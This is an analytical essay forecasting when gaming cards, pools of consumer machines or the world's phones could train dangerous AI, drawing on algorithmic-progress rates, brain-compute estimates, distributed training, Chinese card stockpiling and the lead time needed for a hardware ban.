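Training the largest version of GPT-2 cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy reproduced it in 2024 for $672. The cost fell 64- to 74-fold in five years, or about 2.3 to 2.4 times a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. That is slower than the 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 times a year in the slowest column of the table. If the gap to a 5×10²⁶ target closed only as fast as GPT-2's cost fell, home training would be about 14 years away.

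*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes roughly a tenfold saving to hardware, a threefold saving to using better data and repeating it less, and the rest to keeping the chips busier. The 2019 cost of training GPT-2 is a rough estimate, and a fourfold error in it would change the yearly rate by about a third. Karpathy also wasn't trying to set a record, so the job could have been done for less than $672 by then.

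In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers race to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss on eight H100s. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. Over two years, that is an average speedup of nearly sixfold a year.

Counting from 2024 overstates the yearly saving, though, because the starting recipe was close to the one from 2019 and the volunteers could add five years of other people's discoveries. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, the saving is about 1.6-fold a year, or about 2.2-fold after allowing for better training data. The competition's founder also acknowledges that some of the tricks are specific to such small models.

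At a catch-up rate of 1.6, one card could train a 5×10²⁶ system in about 15 years. At 2.2 it would take about 11.

These rates are probably too low for newer abilities. The speedrun fixes the model's size and the loss it must reach, which excludes learning from a stronger model, training to reason and everything else developers do after pretraining. GPT-2 was also a fairly small training run, so it had less waste to remove than a run in a large data centre.

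Progress is more likely to start fast and slow down as the training run gets smaller. If methods improve 20-fold a year until the gap has shrunk a thousandfold, and 2.2-fold a year after that, the whole gap closes in 6.8 years, in autumn 2033. The switching point is arbitrary, but the example shows that a very high catch-up rate today is compatible with a date in the 2030s. For a target of 5×10²⁶, the early to middle 2030s seem a better central guess than 2029. It is also uncertain whether any method could work with so little computing, and comparisons with the human brain can only partly settle that.

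### Catching up and getting there first

All the high estimates are for matching an ability that some model already has, which is easier than reaching it first. Later developers know that the ability is possible and often know roughly how the first team achieved it. They can also distil the first model, and the computing used to train that model doesn't count towards their own total.

How the forecast applies depends on whether a dangerous model already exists and whether its weights are public. If the weights are public, nobody needs to train another at home. If the developer sells access but keeps the weights, a home trainer could still distil the model, so the high rates are relevant. If no such model exists, perhaps because a ban prevented it, a home trainer has nothing to distil, and the lower rates are a better guide. A ban might reduce those rates too.

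*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* argues that ordinary improvements save a lot of training compute even without a stronger model to learn from. It compares families of models, starting with Gopher from 2021, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short passage, and finds a saving of more than tenfold with no distillation and no AI-written training data. It credits a single change, the Muon method of adjusting parameters, with a saving of about twofold.

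HellaSwag may exaggerate the gain. Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 also did well on it with much less data, possibly because newer web text happens to resemble the test more closely. Still, a large saving without distillation makes it hard to argue that catching up is only copying. Progress towards a new ability is probably slower than the 16 to 60 measured for old ones, but Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6 comes from frontier models, most of which had no stronger model to learn from.

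### The acceleration of 2026

Except for the speedrun's, all these rates come from data that end in 2025 or earlier. Progress has since sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

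In an extreme case, the whole acceleration would come from better methods, last, and help small runs as much as large ones. A catch-up rate of 3 a year would then become about 3⁷, or more than 2,000 a year, and the wait for a 5×10²⁶ target would drop from 8.5 years to 1.5.

The first of those suppositions is false. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI doing the research. Extra computing in a data centre lowers the loss of OpenAI's models but does not improve a gaming card.

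The acceleration may not last either. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president described the model released around the turning point as combining two years of research. On this reading, the flat and steep stretches should be treated as one period, and the long-run rate has changed much less than the graph suggests. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. He also mentions a concern that the graph's shape might be partly an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it.

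Pretraining loss also misses a lot of what makes models capable. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Catch-up in ability was therefore already fast while pretraining loss was barely changing, so a sevenfold change in the loss trend doesn't necessarily mean a sevenfold change in the rate of catch-up in ability.

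A second METR investigation is more useful because it looked at ability directly. After 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out extra computing as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI for research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for the 80% figure from the public version.

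If better methods arrive twice as fast, each year brings two years' savings, so the catch-up rate is squared. For a 5×10²⁶ target, a rate of 3 becomes 9, and the wait falls from 8.5 years to 4.8. A rate of 6 becomes 36, and the wait falls from 5.7 years to 3.1, which would move the date in the table's middle column from autumn 2032 to early 2030. OpenAI thinks a further jump is conceivable as soon as 2027, if AI starts finding basic improvements in pretraining as quickly as it has been solving open problems in mathematics.

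Those improvements would still have to work at the scale of a home computer, and by mid-2026 AI had contributed little at that scale. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to reduce the record training time for NanoGPT, starting from a version that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, cut the time by about 1.5%. Stronger models have come out since, and repeating the trial with them would show whether the acceleration has reached small training runs.

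## How little computing might be enough in principle

Forecasts of home training assume that better methods will keep cutting the computing needed until it fits on one machine. But there might be a limit, called the *compute floor*, which is the least computing with which any method could reach a given ability. If the floor for a dangerous ability is higher than what a home machine can do, training will stay in data centres however good the methods become. Otherwise, better methods could eventually make home training possible unless policy prevents it.

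Nobody knows how little computing power dangerous AI would need. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* points out that engineers can calculate how much uranium they can safely keep in one place, but no similar field exists for computers and AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). A Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, is almost certainly too weak to be dangerous, and the ten largest supercomputers are almost certainly powerful enough, but the minimum could be anywhere between them.

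In 2026 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, argued that it is probably possible "in principle" to train superintelligence on a laptop, but gave no calculation. Someone who replied guessed at the usual basis for such claims, which is that human brains learn far more efficiently than today's AI.

### The argument from the brain

The argument has three premises:

1. A brain learns everything a person knows with a modest amount of computation.
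2. Software on ordinary chips could learn as efficiently as a brain does.
3. A consumer graphics card already computes about as fast as a brain.

If all three assumptions are true, a gaming card could run an AI as capable as a person and, given long enough, train one. Extending this to superintelligence requires the further assumption that exceeding human ability doesn't take much more computing, because the brain shows only how much computing is enough for human ability.

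The third premise depends on how fast a brain computes, which people have estimated in several ways. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) started from the retina, because engineers had already written programs that do similar work. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

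In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the human brain's computing power from the connections between its neurons. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he considered conservatively high.

The most thorough estimate is in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Its main method is to count the signals that cross synapses, the junctions between neurons. There are perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ of these a second, and reproducing the effect of each might take 1 to 100 FLOP, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough,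 given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Carlsmith stressed that these figures are not estimates of the minimum, since the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's.

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, reworked Carlsmith's numbers in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) and called 10¹⁴ FLOP per second a very conservative upper bound. Byrnes took the lower end of the signal count and assumed one FLOP per signal, then argued that even this is too high because it counts the computing needed to simulate neurons rather than to do the job they do. Similarly, a laptop takes vastly longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying two numbers than to multiply them directly. Byrnes guessed that doing the job directly might reduce the computing needed by a factor of 100, but gave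 no justification for that number.

The Super Nintendo, a games console released in 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to make a perfectly faithful software copy of it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, but rougher copies had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

In 1998, Moravec expected computers with the power of a brain to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. The RTX 5090, which launched at $1,999 in early 2025, does about 2×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 10¹⁴ for each $1,000, which matches his figure for the brain. The forecast was close, although the card reaches that speed only when multiplying large grids of numbers, and Moravec was counting general-purpose instructions. The card's price has since more than tripled, but inflation has roughly halved the value of the dollar since 1998, which offsets part of the rise.

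Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2×10¹⁶ calculations a second around 2023. At its launch price, the RTX 5090 fell short by a factor of 200. Kurzweil had written that errors of this size would shift his predicted dates by relatively few years, because the growth of computing would itself speed up. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, closing the gap takes about 16 years.

Memory has lagged much further behind. Moravec assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, so a matching computer would need 100 terabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less.

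### Would a mind fit on one card?

Byrnes thinks the shortage of memory matters little because brains store much less information than one would estimate by counting synapses. At least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, probably holds the kind of knowledge that language models hold, such as vocabulary and facts about the world. Judging by the size of language models, that tenth would compress to about 1 gigabyte, and the whole cortex to roughly 10 gigabytes. A PC with an RTX 4090 and an ordinary 16 gigabytes of memory would have room for it, and the card could read all of it 100 times a second.

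On this basis Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one top gaming PC from January 2023 could run AGI at human speed, and an 85% chance that a PC from 2033 could do so at a fifth of human speed or better. He counted a system as AGI only if it could invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus at the time was that AGI would need 3×10¹⁷ FLOP per second, more than 3,000 times Byrnes's upper bound, though Metaculus used an easier standard for AGI.

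Byrnes later raised the memory estimate to as much as 100 gigabytes, after a reader pointed to people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes kept the headline probabilities, but the upper estimate no longer fits in the memory of any gaming card.

Some commenters on the essay's Alignment Forum copy, *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, thought even that was far too low. One argued that a graphics card reaches its rated speed only if it uses each number it fetches from memory many times, whereas a single brain-like network would use most of them once. At about one byte fetched per operation, 10¹⁴ operations a second would therefore need 100 RTX 4090s. A computer engineer assumed one byte per connection, or 68 terabytes in total, and estimated that a matching machine would need 960 data-centre chips costing $24 million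 altogether.

Byrnes replied that both critics were estimating the computing needed to copy the brain's wiring. Neurons come in small columns of about 100, and a programmer who understood what a column does might write it as one short routine. Byrnes also estimated that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, does about ten times as much "thinking" per FLOP as the brain's language areas, which is rough evidence that the brain is not especially efficient. The estimate treats one pass through GPT-3 as equivalent to a third of a second of human thought, an assumption that is hard to defend or refute.

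Progress in small models since then supports Byrnes's view on memory, at least for what benchmarks measure. A model that fits on one gaming graphics card, without needing terabytes of memory, now scores about as well as the best systems did 11 months before its release.

### Twenty years of learning

All these estimates are for running a mind, and training one takes much more computing. Byrnes quotes an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that training advanced AI could take several hundred million times as much computing as running it for a year. For a person the ratio is about 20, since it takes about 20 years to raise a competent engineer. A card just fast enough to run human-level AI would need about 20 years to train it at the human ratio, and several hundred million years at Karnofsky's.

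Nobody has a good explanation for the difference. One proposal, which Byrnes attributes to Carl Shulman, is that a network as large as the brain would ideally keep learning for millions of years, but our ancestors died long before that. Byrnes suspects this is only part of the answer. People still reach human ability after about 20 years of brain computation, and that total can be compared directly with what a graphics card can compute. The table again assumes that the card achieves 40% of its rated speed.

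| Estimate | Brain's speed (operations per second) | Total over 20 years | Time on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec; Byrnes's upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 6×10²² | 25 years |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10¹⁵ | 6×10²³ | 250 years |
| Kurzweil | 2×10¹⁶ | 1.3×10²⁵ | 5,000 years |

Software that learned as efficiently as a person would need about two and a half years to train on today's best gaming card, even at the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ FLOP per second. The trend-based forecasts already assume more efficient learning than a person's. At a catch-up rate of 6, from autumn 2032 one card could train a 5×10²⁶ FLOP system in a year, using about 1.7×10²² FLOP. That is about a quarter of the computing in a human upbringing by Byrnes's figure and less than a thirtieth by Carlsmith's. If such a system matched a person in every area, the forecast would require learning methods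 several times more efficient than the brain's.

This could be true, since people sleep for a third of those 20 years and spend much of the rest learning things an engineer doesn't need. Evolution also never selected brains for science or programming. Paul Christiano, whom Byrnes quotes, has pointed out that a program can beat any human at chess with a network much smaller than an insect's brain. Byrnes guesses that such a network has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thought a mind no more sophisticated than a crow's could conceivably outdo people at science if it were designed for it.

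The minimum amount of computing therefore depends heavily on the ability. Finding flaws in software might, like chess, take far less computing than a human brain does while growing up, but doing everything a research team does might not be possible with so little.

### What evolution did beforehand

The 20-year totals leave out the hundreds of millions of years in which evolution selected brains that learn well. One reply to Scholl compared training superintelligence on a laptop to growing a particular strain of bacteria in a garage, which is possible but only with a starting culture. The person who replied thought someone could plausibly gather ready-made pieces on a laptop and finish with weeks or months of training, but was much more doubtful about starting from random numbers.

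Evolution could not have passed on much detail, though. Moravec notes that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, less than a gigabyte, for a brain of 100 billion neurons. Most of what an adult brain contains must come from learning. Byrnes believes the inherited part is largely a good design and good settings for the learning process, and that a small team could probably work these out by trial and error.

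But a short recipe can still be very hard to find, just as the combination to a safe is hard to guess even though it is only a few digits long. The compute floor covers only the final training run, not the research needed to discover how to do it. Another reply to Scholl made much the same point about data centres, arguing that people with a working recipe for superintelligence and ten years to study it would find a way to fit it into a single data centre, but that discovering the recipe there would be much harder. A laptop owner would almost certainly depend on a recipe that somebody else had found, probably with far more computing.

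### Costly trial runs and a gap of 100 million

Current training methods give another reason to doubt that a small amount of computing would be enough. Developers cannot teach superintelligence by example, because there are no superintelligent examples to copy. They would have to use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many long attempts at hard problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. One sceptic argued that these attempts take so much computing that Scholl's claim could hold only under an unusually broad definition of either "train" or "laptop".

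The number of attempts can run into the millions. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's DeepMind, played about 5 million games against itself during training, according to Carlsmith. A person playing without a break, at an hour a game, would need 570 years to play that many. A card that writes 110 tokens a second could make about 170,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens each in a year, or several times more by working on many at once.

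This shows that present methods need a lot of computing, but the floor is the least that any possible method would need. People become strong at Go after far fewer games than AlphaGo Zero played, so at least one way of learning needs far fewer trials. The second premise of the brain argument is that someone can write that way of learning as software, and this premise has the least evidence behind it.

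In another exchange, a participant guessed that a future laptop might do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a future training cluster 10²³, or 100 million times as much. The participant called this gap sizeable but not crazy, and argued that anyone confident that the cluster could train superintelligence should expect that the laptop could too, unless they had a detailed theory of why the computing power required falls between the two. This argument is weak by itself, because it would apply almost as well to a pocket calculator.

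The human brain strengthens the case that far less computing might be enough. On Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing speed, 20 years of human learning takes about a millionth of the 9×10²⁹ FLOP that such a cluster would do in 100 days. If software could match the brain's efficiency, most of the gap between the cluster and a laptop would disappear for human-level ability. The laptop would still have to run continuously for 20 years and be about 1,000 times faster than a standard laptop today. If laptop speeds grow 1.4-fold a year, laptops that fast are about two decades away.

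### A home computer from 1995

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, gives a much lower minimum for the computing power needed to run AGI than Byrnes does. In a remark Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if humans eventually got AGI to run on a 1995 home computer, perhaps after a hundred years of work or perhaps a thousand. Yudkowsky also thought a superintelligence could probably fit a human-equivalent mind on a 286, a chip from 1982.

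Byrnes could find no written justification for the claim that a 286 could be enough, or for the same claim about a 1995 computer. The 286 seems too weak because even a few operations per pixel of live video would exceed its speed, and its 16-megabyte memory limit leaves very little room for knowledge of the world. A 1995 computer is harder to rule out, but nobody has shown that it would be enough.

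In a conversation with Ngo published in early 2022, Yudkowsky rejects the brain as a yardstick for how much computing general intelligence needs. Brains and computers use energy so differently that the energy needs of one are almost no guide to those of the other, and he expects the same of computation. If he is right, the minimum could be far below the brain's level. But we would also lose the best evidence that the minimum is low, because the brain is the only known example of general intelligence.

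*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that old machines have real limits. Programmers long ago got everything they could out of the Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s, and no engineer will ever make a modern game engine run on it. The comparison is fair for very old computers but applies less to a modern graphics card, because AI methods are still far from fully optimized, as the rapid gains in the NanoGPT speedrun show.

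### A sudden, far cheaper method

If dangerous AI needs little computing in principle, a single discovery could bring requirements most of the way down to that minimum at once. Trend lines leave this possibility out because they extend the average of past improvements. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* describes the extreme version, in which a small team with very little computing takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. As Byrnes notes, people do far more experiments on small clusters than on the largest ones, so a university group or a startup could be the first to find a method that improves much faster with scale.

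A discovery that cut the computing needed by a factor of 1,000 would shorten the wait for a 5×10²⁶ target from 8.5 years to 3.7 at a catch-up rate of 3, and from 5.7 years to 2.5 at a rate of 6. No recorded advance has made so large a cut. The transformer, probably the most important single advance in language models, reduced computing needs by a factor of 7 according to one estimate and a few tens according to others, depending on scale.

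In 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. One reader objected that researchers would probably find and publish a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another thought this unlikely because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. That figure is in line with the results of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, but it describes improvements to the present kind of AI, so it is weak evidence about the different kind of method the first reader feared.

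Even if dangerous AI needs little computing in principle, that doesn't establish when anyone will be able to build it. In 1998 Moravec expected the largest supercomputers to be more than powerful enough to match a brain within a decade. By 2020 Japan's Fugaku did 4×10¹⁷ FLOP per second, 4,000 times Moravec's requirement, but nobody had the software to match a brain. Kurzweil had warned that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. Even Byrnes's 75% estimate applies only about three years after it becomes widely known how to build AGI, and it doesn't cover when that will be.

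Planners would do better to treat a breakthrough of this kind as a risk in every year than to try to predict its date. Nobody has a good estimate of the yearly risk, but even a 1% chance each year would add up to nearly 10% over a decade.

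## Many consumer machines used together

One graphics card probably won't be able to train a dangerous system before the 2030s, if it ever can, but a project can use many cards. If 10,000 cards worked together perfectly, they would do in an hour what one card does in more than a year. Real pools of cards fall far short of that, and the size of the shortfall depends on whether they are running a finished model or training a new one.

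### Running a model on several machines

One of the best open-weight models takes up about a terabyte, so holding it in memory needs 32 RTX 5090s or eight Apple laptops with the maximum memory. Splitting a trained model between machines works fairly well because the model processes its input in a series of layers. Each machine can hold a few layers and pass a small set of numbers to the next for each token.

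At $7,000 each, 32 cards cost about $220,000. A small company that can afford them can run large open-weight models, which trail the frontier by four to eight months. People with a single card have to wait for smaller models of the same ability, so they trail the frontier by one to two and a half years.

### Why training is harder to share

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. Common methods use about 16 bytes per parameter, because the machine stores each weight along with its next adjustment and a running record of past adjustments. Without using the computer's slower ordinary memory, an RTX 5090 has room to train about 2 billion parameters, and a phone has room for well under a billion. A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 RTX 5090s to hold one copy during training.

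The links between machines are a bigger problem. Usually, every machine has a copy of the model and works on different text. After each step, the machines exchange their adjustments and average them so the copies stay identical. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the adjustments take up about 2 gigabytes, which a data-centre link carries in a fraction of a second. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second takes more than 13 minutes to send them, although the card may have computed the step in a few seconds.

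Home machines are also unreliable because they overheat, lose their connections and go to sleep. If the others wait for the slowest, one bad laptop can delay thousands of machines. Even when every machine works, adding more eventually stops helping, because each one increases the amount of text the pool processes in a single training step. Epoch AI points out that beyond a certain amount, adding more text per step brings steadily less benefit.

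Communication-efficient training reduces the delay from slow links by having each machine take many steps alone before the pool averages the results. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, matched ordinary training on small language models while exchanging adjustments only once every 500 steps. At that interval, the 13-minute upload adds an average of less than two seconds per step.

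Slow links therefore no longer rule out training over the internet for a model that fits on every machine. For a model with a trillion parameters, however, the adjustments take up 2 terabytes. The same home connection would need nine days to upload them, so the pool could average its work only about 40 times a year. Compressing the adjustments reduces the upload time, but each house would still have to hold the whole model or share it with others, and splitting it between houses means sending data over the slow links at every training step.

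This helps explain why the biggest decentralised projects have not used home computers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, the largest successful decentralised run so far reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it used AI chips in different places. If a frontier run takes 5×10²⁶ FLOP, the decentralised run took about 5×10²³, somewhat more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. A single RTX 5090 would need 200 years to do that much computation.

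Barnett nevertheless considers distributed training one of the main ways around a legal limit on training, because a project could use many clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring. Possible responses include capping the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, lowering the permitted size of clusters, and having internet providers look for suspicious traffic, though Barnett doubts that looking for such traffic would catch a competent adversary. Gaming cards would count towards a memory cap only if the law treated them as AI hardware.

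### How much sooner a pool could train a dangerous model

The table shows when a pool of RTX 5090s could complete a 5×10²⁶ FLOP training run within a year. It assumes that the pool loses nine tenths of its computing capacity to waiting and failures and, as before, that hardware improves 1.4-fold annually.

| Machines | Cost at today's prices | Catch-up rate of 3 | Catch-up rate of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
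| 1 card, no losses | $7,000 | mid-2035 | autumn 2032 |
| 100 cards | $700,000 | late 2033 | summer 2031 |
| 10,000 cards | $70 million | summer 2030 | mid-2029 |
| 1 million cards | $7 billion | mid-2027 | spring 2027 |

The 90% loss is a guess, but if the pool lost half its computing instead, the dates would be only about a year earlier. The table's dates are too early for large models, which may not fit on the cards at all. But many improvements in training save the most on large runs, so a large pool would benefit from more of them than one card would.

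A pool of gaming cards will probably be able to run or train dangerous AI before a single card can, possibly by several years. But most of the public couldn't build such a pool. A hobbyist can buy one card without anyone noticing, while 10,000 cards require an organisation, a lot of electricity and $70 million. Anyone with that budget would normally rent AI chips instead, so a pool this size matters mainly for people who can't get AI chips because of the law or an export ban.

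### China's option of stockpiling gaming cards

A government could avoid home connections by buying gaming cards and putting them in a data centre. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wrote before GPT-5 came out, examines how far China could get this way. American rules bar the export of the most advanced AI chips to China but largely exempt gaming cards. Chinese workshops were already fitting these cards with better memory and reshaping them for data centres.

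The study simulates three scenarios up to 2035. In the baseline, Chinese buyers import cards legally, in quantities too small to provoke tighter controls. In the second, they invest massively and keep broad access to the market. IAPS regards that as an upper bound, because American regulators would probably take countermeasures against imports on that scale. In the third, enforcement improves and the buyers have to smuggle some cards.

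A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards within ten years. Better policy and enforcement would cut that to about a third. IAPS estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035, because data-centre chips are improving more quickly. The stockpile would still be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much computing as IAPS then expected GPT-5 to need.

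A Chinese stockpile of a million gaming cards would not be enough to keep up with the best American companies. If a gaming card is a third as fast as an H100, a million of them equal about 330,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's data centres alone at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. It also estimates that the world's total capacity in AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a stockpile that takes a decade to build would be a shrinking share of that total. IAPS expected the stockpile to provide at most a fifth as much computing as the AI chips China would make itself, and concluded that China would have little reason to use gaming cards unless its own chips fell short of expectations.

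The main attraction of consumer cards was their price. IAPS found that a top gaming card cost less than a tenth as much as a data-centre chip and offered three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. The memory shortage has nearly eliminated this advantage. When an RTX 5090 cost $2,000, $26,000 bought either one H100 or 13 RTX 5090s, which could do more than four times as much training at a third of the H100's speed each. At $7,000 per card, the same money buys fewer than four, which do about 1.2 times as much training as the H100, before counting the extra electricity. If each card is only a fifth as fast as an H100, the H100 is cheaper for the same amount of training.

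### Five to ten per cent of the world's devices

Most consumer machines are far weaker than gaming cards, but there are billions of them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, considers whether people could use these machines to get around its proposed agreement between the United States and China. Alexander, some of whose writing it includes, reports that the group estimates training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together.

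Alexander doesn't give the inputs, but a rough version of the sum is easy to build. Suppose people have 7 billion phones and computers in use, and the average one does 10¹² FLOP per second, about the speed of a standard laptop. Running flat out for 100 days, all of them together would do

7×10⁹ × 10¹² × 8.64×10⁶ ≈ 6×10²⁸ FLOP.

A run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP is about 0.8% of that. The share would be the published 5 to 10% if the pool wasted between 83% and 92% of its rated speed, which seems reasonable or even generous for phones on home connections. A model ten times as large would give a similar percentage with no waste, but no real pool would be that efficient.

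On these assumptions, all the phones and computers on Earth have about as much computing power as 7 million H100s. Dean (2025) estimated in *Compute Forecast* that the stock of AI chips was equivalent to 10 million H100s in early 2025, so AI chips had probably overtaken phones and computers by then.

Five to ten per cent of 7 billion devices is 350 to 700 million. Alexander thinks the Chinese government might just manage to enlist that many, but not in secret, and concludes that today's phones and laptops need no controls.

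The plan would change if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its present level. Governments would then cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, require new designs that cannot train AI, or do both. Astral Codex Ten says that at the current growth rate, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s, though an economic boom driven by AI could bring it forward.

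Doubling by mid-2035 implies growth of about 8% a year. That is plausible while memory is scarce and consumer chips aren't improving. But if Alexander is counting computing power, not the number of devices, the date depends heavily on the shortage lasting. If chips started improving 1.4-fold a year again and sales held steady, production would double by the second half of 2028.

### The percentage shrinks every year

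The estimate of 5 to 10% is for today's training methods. The next table changes only the methods, with the target still a mid-2026 frontier model and the number of devices still 7 billion.

| Middle of | Catch-up rate of 3 | Catch-up rate of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5–10% (350–700 million devices) | 5–10% (350–700 million devices) |
| 2028 | 0.6–1.1% (39–78 million) | 0.14–0.28% (10–19 million) |
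| 2030 | 0.06–0.12% (4–9 million) | 0.004–0.008% (270,000–540,000) |
| 2035 | 0.0003–0.0005% (18,000–36,000) | about a millionth of 1% (35–70) |

The last figure is too low to take literally, because seventy phones have less than a terabyte of memory in total and many of the savings behind a catch-up rate of 6 would not apply to such a small run. A frontier model of mid-2026 may also not be dangerous enough to matter. If a dangerous model takes 100 times as much computing, all the devices in the world would not be enough today, but 5 to 10% of them would be enough by autumn 2030 at a rate of 3, or by early 2029 at a rate of 6.

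Even with those allowances, the trigger is tied to the wrong quantity. A doubling of consumer computing matters because it halves the share of the world's devices that a project needs. Better methods also halve that share, in under eight months at a catch-up rate of 3 and in under five at a rate of 6. Methods would matter no more than the doubling of production by mid-2035 only if the catch-up rate were about 1.08.

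The AI Futures Project's plan would partly address this by also holding back algorithmic progress, so that AI improves mainly through more computing. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, lists better chips and algorithms among the three biggest risks of moving too slowly. He argues that once someone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, two rivals can no longer trust each other's promises, because either could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He thinks cheap measures could slow this progress, but stopping it entirely might take authoritarian ones.

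The trigger would still come too late if methods improved more slowly. At a catch-up rate of 1.5, half the lowest rate in the table, a project in mid-2035 would need 0.13 to 0.26% of the world's devices, or 9 to 18 million. The plan would also make AI research public, so anyone assembling a pool would have the latest methods. A better trigger would combine the growth in consumer computing with the improvement in methods. At a catch-up rate of 3 or 6, it would go off within months of the plan taking effect. New chip designs would not change the billions of older devices already in people's homes, which is another reason not to wait until the mid-2030s.

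## How much notice a ban needs

A law requiring new chip designs would take effect only as fast as people replaced their old machines. Other bans have delays of their own, and the *lead time* adds them together:

lead time = recognising the danger + agreeing a law or treaty + building the means to check it + waiting for old hardware to leave use + a margin for error in the forecast

The last three parts come after the law passes, so their total is how long before the dangerous point a legislature has to vote. Work has to start earlier, by the total of all the parts. Some of the work can overlap. For example, engineers can develop inspection equipment while diplomats negotiate, if someone will pay for equipment that no treaty yet requires.

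### How much warning there is

Governments get some warning because large developers usually reach an ability first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that cheaper training lets more people reach a given ability and also lets the biggest spenders reach new ones. In its example, a large company is the first to train a model with a dangerous ability. A smaller company does so next, and eventually an individual can too, but by then the large company is well ahead again. The large companies' models therefore show roughly what home computers will be able to do later.

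AI policy researcher Helen Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls this interval the *adaptation buffer*. It begins when people can clearly forecast a dangerous ability and ends when that ability is widely available. Toner wants to use it to build defences, such as better disease monitoring and help for power companies with their security. She thinks trying to contain a given ability permanently would be invasive and would fail anyway. She compares it to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land because of the traces of uranium in its soil. But a temporary ban can lengthen the buffer, and it has to be working before the buffer ends.

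The time available to ban running a model at home is the lag of one to two and a half years before consumer hardware can run a comparable model, plus however early the forecast came. In a rough example from biology, OpenAI warned in February 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. AISI published its trial results in December 2025. If the lag is counted from then, similar help would be available on a gaming card between December 2026 and June 2028, 22 to 40 months after the warning.

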